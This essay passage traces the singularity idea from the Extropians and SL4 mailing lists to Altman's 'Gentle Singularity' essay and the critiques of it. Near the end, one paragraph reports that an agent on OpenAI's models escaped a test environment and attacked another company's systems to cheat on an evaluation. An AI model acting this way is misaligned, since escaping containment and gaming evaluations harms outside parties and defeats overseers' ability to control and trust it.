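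Whether people would stay in charge of solving problems after a merger with machines depends on what the human part contributes. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz points to chess, where Vinge had wanted to see teams of humans and computers. For a time such teams could beat computers playing alone, but computers later improved so much that the human partner added nothing. Kurzweil could reply that the player in a team still has an ordinary brain, whereas a merged person would not. But if the added parts did nearly all the useful thinking, it would be hard to say in what sense a human being was still solving the problem.

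### A small circle and its records

The surviving archive of the Extropians list contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people. Contributors took several terms from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which "Powers" live in a region called the Transcend. This vocabulary probably affected which questions seemed natural. People are more likely to ask whether a Power will be kind than which company owns it or who pays for its electricity. Hanson, who was trained in economics, did ask about the economics.

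The mailing lists also became more selective over time. The Extropians list was open to anyone, but Yudkowsky vetted members of the Singularitarian list. He then ran SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and advanced topics usually took priority over the basics. Such rules help experts get work done, but they also keep out newcomers who doubt the basics. Yudkowsky had acknowledged a similar limitation in his reply to the 1998 symposium, regretting that he had written it for people who already had a position. Chalmers noted that academics, for their part, had mostly ignored the subject and left it to internet forums, popular books and the institute's own meetings.

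Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association partly to develop a more academically respectable movement. Bostrom recalls that they wanted it to be free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. His later work at Oxford brought the subject to readers who would not have joined an email list.

But the circle remained small. Dai ran a mailing list about the theory that all possible universes exist. In 2010 he found that, of the three authors he had cited in its founding message, two were advisers to the Singularity Institute and the third had spoken at its conference. These people influenced one another, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among strangers. The replies to Dai also show how little the 2007 division had helped outsiders. A newcomer calling himself Skeletori argued that self-improving machines would get stuck on plateaus. After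 one long answer, he said he had not understood until then what people meant by a technological singularity.

Open archives make it possible to check participants' memories. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a former member, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list where Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI was dangerous by default. The author admits to being hazy on dates, and the memoir omits the Singularitarian list of 1999. Yudkowsky himself dates his full conviction of the danger to two or three years after SL4 began, so the memoir probably compresses several years into one. The period from April 1999 to July 2000 is harder to check because Yudkowsky asked members of the Singularitarian list to treat most messages as semi-confidential.

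More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More met again in a debate in January 2026. Yudkowsky, who had once wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, now argued that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres that broke the rules. More stressed the danger of going without advanced AI, because ageing was killing everyone and AI might help to stop it. Vita-More told the others that they had known each other for decades and were all good people, but "We're not aligned", according to Mindplex's reporter, who says he is on the transhumanist side.

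### Altman's gentle singularity

The vocabulary of the 1990s has since reached AI companies. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes the event horizon to be the point where AI begins to improve itself. If that is what Altman meant, he used the name of one of Yudkowsky's schools, the event horizon, for the central idea of another, the intelligence explosion. He also included the third, accelerating change, by describing progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

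The essay names none of the people who argued on the Extropians list, though Altman has acknowledged some of them elsewhere. In 2015 he praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, and in 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in advanced AI and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. These remarks are good evidence of influence on OpenAI's founding, but not on the essay. The gradual change the essay describes is closest to Max More's Surge, and its curve resembles Alexander Chislenko's horizon, which moves as people approach it. But Altman could easily have reached both ideas by himself.

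Altman was more definite about dates than the event-horizon school would allow. He expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, which that year's machine proofs bore out, and robots that could do real-world tasks to arrive perhaps in 2027. He thought people would find "new things to do and new things to want", and that they had a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people and not much about machines. He suggested that a farmer from a thousand years ago might think many of today's jobs were games, and he hoped future jobs would look just as fake to us while satisfying the people who did them.

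Mowshowitz objected that people's past adaptation to new tools is a poor guide to how they would adapt to superintelligent machines. When earlier tools took over some tasks, people were still better at others, but superintelligent machines would be better at nearly every task. New desires would create work for people only if customers wanted a person to do it. He added that people could not adapt if the machines killed them.

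In July 2026 Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." An agent running on OpenAI's models had just escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a research director, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the models were still pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could shut them down. Vinge's 1998 standard was only whether superhuman intelligence had arrived, so neither the escape nor OpenAI's ability to shut the models down settles the matter.

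Under Altman's plan, developers first solve alignment, so that AI does what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This puts safety first, reversing the priorities of the 1999 list. Altman left society to decide the limits on how superintelligence could be used, saying only that the sooner this conversation began, the better. Mowshowitz complained that Altman was in effect waiting until after the Singularity to work out how to deal with it. Altman proposed no limits for people to discuss, and he did not explain how everyone could be free to use a superintelligence as they liked if it also had to serve what people wanted collectively.
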